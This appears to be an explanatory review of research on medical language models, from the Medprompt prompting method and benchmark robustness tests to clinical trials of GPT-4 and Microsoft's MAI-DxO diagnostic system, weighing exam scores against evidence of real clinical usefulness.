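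Nori and colleagues warned of "a large gap" between doing well on exams and being useful in a clinic. A small change in a prompt's wording or an update to the model can change GPT-4's answer. Its fluent writing makes invented facts hard to spot, and researchers knew little about how biases in medical writing affect its advice. The team called for "extreme caution" in high-stakes uses and expected early uses to be lower-stakes, with experts checking the output.

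In the same part of the paper, the researchers also argue, more hopefully, that GPT-4's results, particularly on Step 3, suggest that the model and its successors can contribute to clinical reasoning and daily medical work. Step 3 is an attractive example because it is the last exam before a doctor may practise unsupervised. The part of the exam that most resembles practice is a set of 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient over time, but the researchers left these out and scored GPT-4 only on the multiple-choice questions.

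Later researchers changed the questions to see whether models would still score highly. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 92.65 to 83.82 percent, while that of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.88 to 42.65 percent.

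Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should score the same on both versions. That is a little too strict, because choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option with confidence, which is harder than recognising a good answer. The study also had no doctors sit the altered test for comparison. But Llama's score fell by 38 points, which is too large a drop to ignore and suggests that it often picked the option that looked familiar.

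Horvitz co-wrote two papers that challenge exam scores in similar ways. In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) had one language model add misleading details about a patient's background to MedQA questions, without changing the right answer, until another model got them wrong. In one case, details about a boy's poor immigrant family and their herbal remedies helped to change a correct diagnosis of sickle cell disease to a wrong one. This is an imperfect example, because the added text also mentioned a family history of another blood disorder, which a doctor might reasonably consider.

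The other paper, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), is a Microsoft study with Horvitz among its 28 authors. It tested six models on medical questions with images. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5 scored 80.89 percent with the images and 67.56 percent without them. The team also identified 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone, a step missing in 2023. GPT-5 still got 37.7 percent of these right without the image, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

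Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions to find out where the extra correct answers came from. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly 20 percent. The original set of options had evidently helped it guess, either because the question was in its training data or because certain options tend to appear together.

GPT-4o, a later model related to GPT-4, scored 3.4 percent on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Refusing lowers an exam score, but it is the right response in a clinic when a scan is missing.

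For 40 questions, the team also replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The team concedes that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so this is weaker evidence than the result with no image.

### Trials with doctors and patients

Besides testing the models on exams, researchers have measured what happens when people use them, and Horvitz co-wrote one of the early trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 50 American doctors into two groups. Both had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases and could use their normal reference sources, but only one group could use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and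 the next steps.

The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it 74 percent. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92 percent.

The 92 percent result is better evidence against contamination than the MELD results. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. It also had to write out its diagnoses and evidence instead of choosing from listed answers. But the result comes from only six cases, and doctors had already gathered and summarised the facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

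The trial also shows that people don't automatically gain a model's ability by using it. Nobody has established why. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation.

Other trials were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain part of the gain.

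Horvitz is the last author of *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial that redesigned how doctors and GPT-4 work together. It gave 70 doctors a customised GPT-4 that analysed the case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors who consulted it from the start averaged 85 percent. Those who first answered without it averaged 75 percent, then 82 percent after consulting it, though some of that rise could have come from taking a second look. The model alone scored 90 percent in the paper's abstract and 87 percent in its results section, so the doctors still added nothing measurable to its score.

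Members of the public had much more trouble. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

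When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues studied closely, the person's opening message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

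Bean and colleagues also gave the models MedQA questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right. This is the most direct evidence that an exam score can't predict how well a model will help a patient. The participants weren't ill, however, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully.

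Studies in working clinics have begun to appear. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced a study of Google's medical system AMIE in a primary care clinic. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported a randomised trial in Kenya that measured the health of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The 103 clinical officers who treated them have a three-year diploma, and such officers provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of the officers, GPT-4o checked their notes as they typed and flagged possible mistakes.

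Experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits judged that the officers with GPT-4o more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients and 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with GPT-4o, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Reviewers found no sign that the system had harmed anyone.

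In 1,000 cases where GPT-4o had raised its most serious alert, experts rated about 92 percent of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5 percent of cases. There was also little room for improvement, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

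## How Medprompt raised the scores, and what replaced it

In 2023 the leading model on MedQA was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. Many researchers assumed that a general model needed such training to match a specialist. That assumption had some support, since among earlier and much smaller models, the ones trained on biomedical papers had clearly done better. In November, Nori and colleagues tested whether it still held for a model as large as GPT-4, changing only the prompt and not the model itself.

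Med-PaLM 2 also relied on elaborate prompts. Clinicians wrote worked examples for it, and answering one question could take 44 runs of the model. Medprompt takes five runs and doesn't need clinicians to write examples.

### One question, step by step

Medprompt starts from a training set of questions that have known answers and are not part of the test. One describes a 22-year-old marathon runner whose ribs hurt on long runs. Two of his ribs don't move properly when he breathes out, and the candidate has to choose which of four muscles would help correct this. GPT-4 wrote that the main muscle involved was not among the options, but that the pectoralis minor starts from the third to fifth ribs and can pull them down. Its answer was correct, so the question and GPT-4's reasoning could go into a store of worked examples.

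Medprompt discards any training question that GPT-4 answers incorrectly. This filter can't catch bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-4 was given the correct answers. According to one passage, the researchers supplied the correct answer along with the question, which would make the filter nearly pointless. In both the printed prompt and the formal algorithm, GPT-4 works out the answer itself, so that is probably what happened.

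An OpenAI program then turns every question into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a test question Q arrives, Medprompt compares its embedding v_Q with the embedding v_q of each stored question:

distance = 1 − (v_q · v_Q) ÷ (‖v_q‖ × ‖v_Q‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The five closest questions go into the prompt with their reasoning. A test question about a rower's sore ribs would probably retrieve the question about the marathon runner.

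GPT-4 now reasons about the new question and picks an option. It does this five times. The options are in a different order each time because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions, whatever they contain. Suppose it picks the same muscle three times, under the letters B, D and A, and other muscles twice. Medprompt counts the votes for each muscle, not each letter, and returns the muscle with three votes.

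### The comparison with Med-PaLM 2

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the nine sets. The last six are medical subjects from MMLU.

| Question set | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US, four options) | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| PubMedQA | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3 | 79.1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 95.8 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Anatomy | 84.4 | 89.6 |
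| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| College biology | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| College medicine | 83.2 | 89.0 |

The paper's abstract describes the MedQA result as a 27 percent reduction in errors. Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5 percent of the 1,273 questions wrong, or about 172, and Medprompt got 9.8 percent wrong, or about 125:

(13.5 − 9.8) ÷ 13.5 = 27%

The arithmetic is right, but the 27 percent amounts to only 47 questions. The paper also says that Medprompt outperformed all other models on every set, but its own table shows a tie on professional medicine. The win on PubMedQA comes to one question in 500. The lead of almost seven points on MedMCQA, which has 4,183 questions, is much more convincing.

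The comparison favours Google in one respect, because its researchers tried several prompting methods and reported the best for each set, while Medprompt used the same method throughout. But the result doesn't show whether medical training is worth having, because the two systems were built on different general models and GPT-4 may have been the better one. A cleaner experiment would compare GPT-4 fine-tuned on medicine with GPT-4 using Medprompt. Nori and colleagues thought fine-tuning and prompting might work well together.

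Medprompt still needs a supply of medical questions with the right answers marked, and Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on parts of the same collections. But Medprompt removes the need for experts to write the explanations.

Repeatedly adjusting a prompt against the same questions risks overfitting, which means finding a method that works on those questions but not on others. The researchers therefore held back a random fifth of the questions in each dataset and didn't look at them until they had finished. Medprompt averaged 91.3 percent on these questions and 90.6 percent on the rest, so overfitting is unlikely. The check can't rule out contamination, because both parts could have been in GPT-4's training data.

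Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine, despite its name. On eight other sets, it scored an average of 7.3 points more than GPT-4 with no examples, almost the same as its 7.1-point gain on the medical sets. Two of the eight were nursing exams, which are close to medicine, but the others included law, philosophy and electrical engineering.

### Where the gain came from

The researchers added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed on MedQA. The written reasoning added 3.4 points, while the examples and the shuffled vote each added 2.2. These figures are approximate because they depend on the order in which the parts were added. Increasing to 20 examples and 11 votes raised the score only to 90.6 percent.

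In March, the team had seen no benefit from a simpler reasoning prompt on GPT-4. The Medprompt paper doesn't discuss the change, but one of its experiments suggests that the kind of reasoning matters. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8 percent when the examples contained the clinicians' explanations from Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9 percent when they contained its own. GPT-4's explanations were longer and broken into smaller steps. Such examples may show the model how much to write before answering, which a simpler prompt doesn't specify. The vote then gives some protection when one line of reasoning goes wrong early.

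The model had also changed between the two tests. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) mention in a follow-up study, *From Medprompt to o1*, that the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. The Medprompt paper's 81.4 percent for plain 5-shot prompting is the original GPT-4's score from March 2023. Some of the 8.8-point gain over that baseline may therefore come from the newer model.

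Neither paper separates the two, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the 3.4 points for reasoning from the 86.9 percent leaves 83.5 percent, about two points above the March score. By this estimate, the newer model or some other change in the setup accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain.

The follow-up also lists two scores under GPT-4 Turbo for a Japanese licensing exam held in February 2024, 87.3 percent with 5-shot prompting and 92.7 percent with Medprompt. A footnote attributes the 5-shot column to the March 2023 paper, but that can't be true of an exam held the following year. If the column heading is right, Medprompt added 5.4 points on the same model, so the method probably does account for most of the gains.

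### A model that reasons without being told

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The company had trained the model to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview the MedQA questions with a plain prompt and no examples. It scored 96.0 percent, making about 51 mistakes, compared with 125 for Medprompt.

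Examples in the prompt had helped GPT-4, but five of them significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, perhaps because they confused the model. On the other test sets, they made little difference or lowered the score. Voting still helped on every set, and so did prompting the model to reason more. One prompt described a user who was in an emergency and needed a quick answer, while another included the line "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong". The second prompt produced more reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning.

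On the Japanese exam, o1-preview correctly answered 270 of 275 untranslated questions, or 98.2 percent. The exam took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the questions. The pass mark is around 80 percent, but human candidates face a harder test because the researchers left out questions with images or several right answers, and ignored a rule that fails anyone who chooses four or more "forbidden" options.

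o1-preview didn't beat GPT-4 on every test. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher on clinical knowledge, 95.8 percent to 93.6 percent. On Step 3 of the USMLE Self Assessment, o1-preview scored 80.7 percent, slightly below the original GPT-4's 81.3 percent with no examples. But on Step 3 of the free Sample Exam, the score rose from 89.8 to 96.4 percent. o1-preview did about equally well on the two versions of Steps 1 and 2, which suggests that contamination of the free questions doesn't explain the difference.

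Accuracy had also become expensive. Answering all the MedQA questions with GPT-4o cost about $5 with a few examples in the prompt, for a score of 88 percent, and about $50 with Medprompt, for 92 percent. With five votes per question, o1-preview scored 96 percent for about $500. Each step added about 51 correct answers, at roughly 90 cents each for the first step and $9 each for the second. Still, o1-preview without the voting was cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo.

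The follow-up suggests that models should themselves weigh the value of further reasoning against its cost, which is now charged per token. It cites Horvitz's papers from 1987 and 1988 on how to do this, which was also the subject of his dissertation.

Nori and colleagues warned that o1-preview's scores left little room for improvement on many of these tests. Researchers at Google had found that a small share of MedQA questions had wrong answer keys, missing information or ambiguous wording. A model that scores 96 percent may already be answering nearly all the sound questions correctly, and a higher score could just mean that its answers match the errors in the key.

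### From exam questions to whole cases

Microsoft's next test dropped the multiple-choice format. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), again with Horvitz as last author, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. The doctor or model starts with only two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. The score depends on accuracy and on what the visits and tests would have cost.

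A language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. In early trials, it answered "Not Available" when asked for a test the original doctors had never run, which revealed that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers changed it to invent a plausible result instead. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but found none that revealed the diagnosis.

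The researchers also built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, and another picks tests to tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons the patient could have found in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

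| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's post announcing the results, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), put MAI-DxO's accuracy at more than four times that of experienced physicians. But o3 alone was almost four times as accurate as the physicians. A single panel added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and its main benefit was a 40 percent reduction in cost. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

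The doctors were also at a serious disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers barred them from search engines and other online medical sources, because the answers were on the internet. The doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and add that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in every patient could do well on this test and still be dangerous in general practice.

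A revised study, published in Science on 22 October 2026, found that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The ratio was smaller than before because some doctors could now look things up. Park's Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) gives accuracy of 83 percent for MAI-DxO, 36 percent for doctors with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 percent for doctors without them. On a new set of emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

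Most of the score again came from the underlying model. A Ukrainian report by Sizov (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, says that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9 percent on the difficult cases, at about $8,400 each. Adding MAI-DxO raised the score by about four points and saved about $3,000 a case. The report treats these costs as the price of running the AI, but the 2025 paper counted visits and tests, and put the model's own running cost at about 15 cents a case. With the newer GPT-5.5, MAI-DxO raised the score from 72 to almost 87 percent, so elaborate prompting can still help a great deal. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent with or without MAI-DxO.

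*GraphDx* (2026), a rival diagnostic system, already uses MAI-DxO as a baseline. MAI-DxO's effect on patients is unknown. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with those of the patients' doctors. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also consult MAI-DxO. Park reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned.

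### General and specialist models since Medprompt

Google's medical models briefly regained the lead on MedQA in 2024, when Med-Gemini, fine-tuned on medical data and able to search the web, scored 91.1 percent. o1-preview then scored higher without medical fine-tuning or web search. Most newer comparisons also favour general models. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested models on 4,844 questions from real meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients. DeepSeek's general models did best, and three of the four medical models came last. Even the best model made unsupported claims in 11.8 percent of its answers.

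Such rankings don't separate the effect of medical training from the effect of size, since the leading general models are often far larger than the medical ones. Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is more informative. Google's MedGemma is a medical version of its small general model Gemma 3. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), neither of the two MedGemma versions tested on photographs of wounds beat plain Gemma 3. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models judge biomedical research papers. It made several such comparisons and found a significant difference in only one pair.

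Medical training does seem to help with narrower tasks. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5 percent, close to the 80.2 percent of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders, but did worse than the best of them on open-ended work such as planning treatment. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for combining general models with specialist models for particular types of medical data. Their combination did better than either kind alone on three clinical tasks.

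Microsoft is now training a medical model too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said the company was working with the Mayo Clinic on a health model due in 2027, Sizov reports. He hopes it will predict how a patient's medical record will develop. Medprompt was never tested on that kind of task, and a general model that has seen few such records may well need the extra training.
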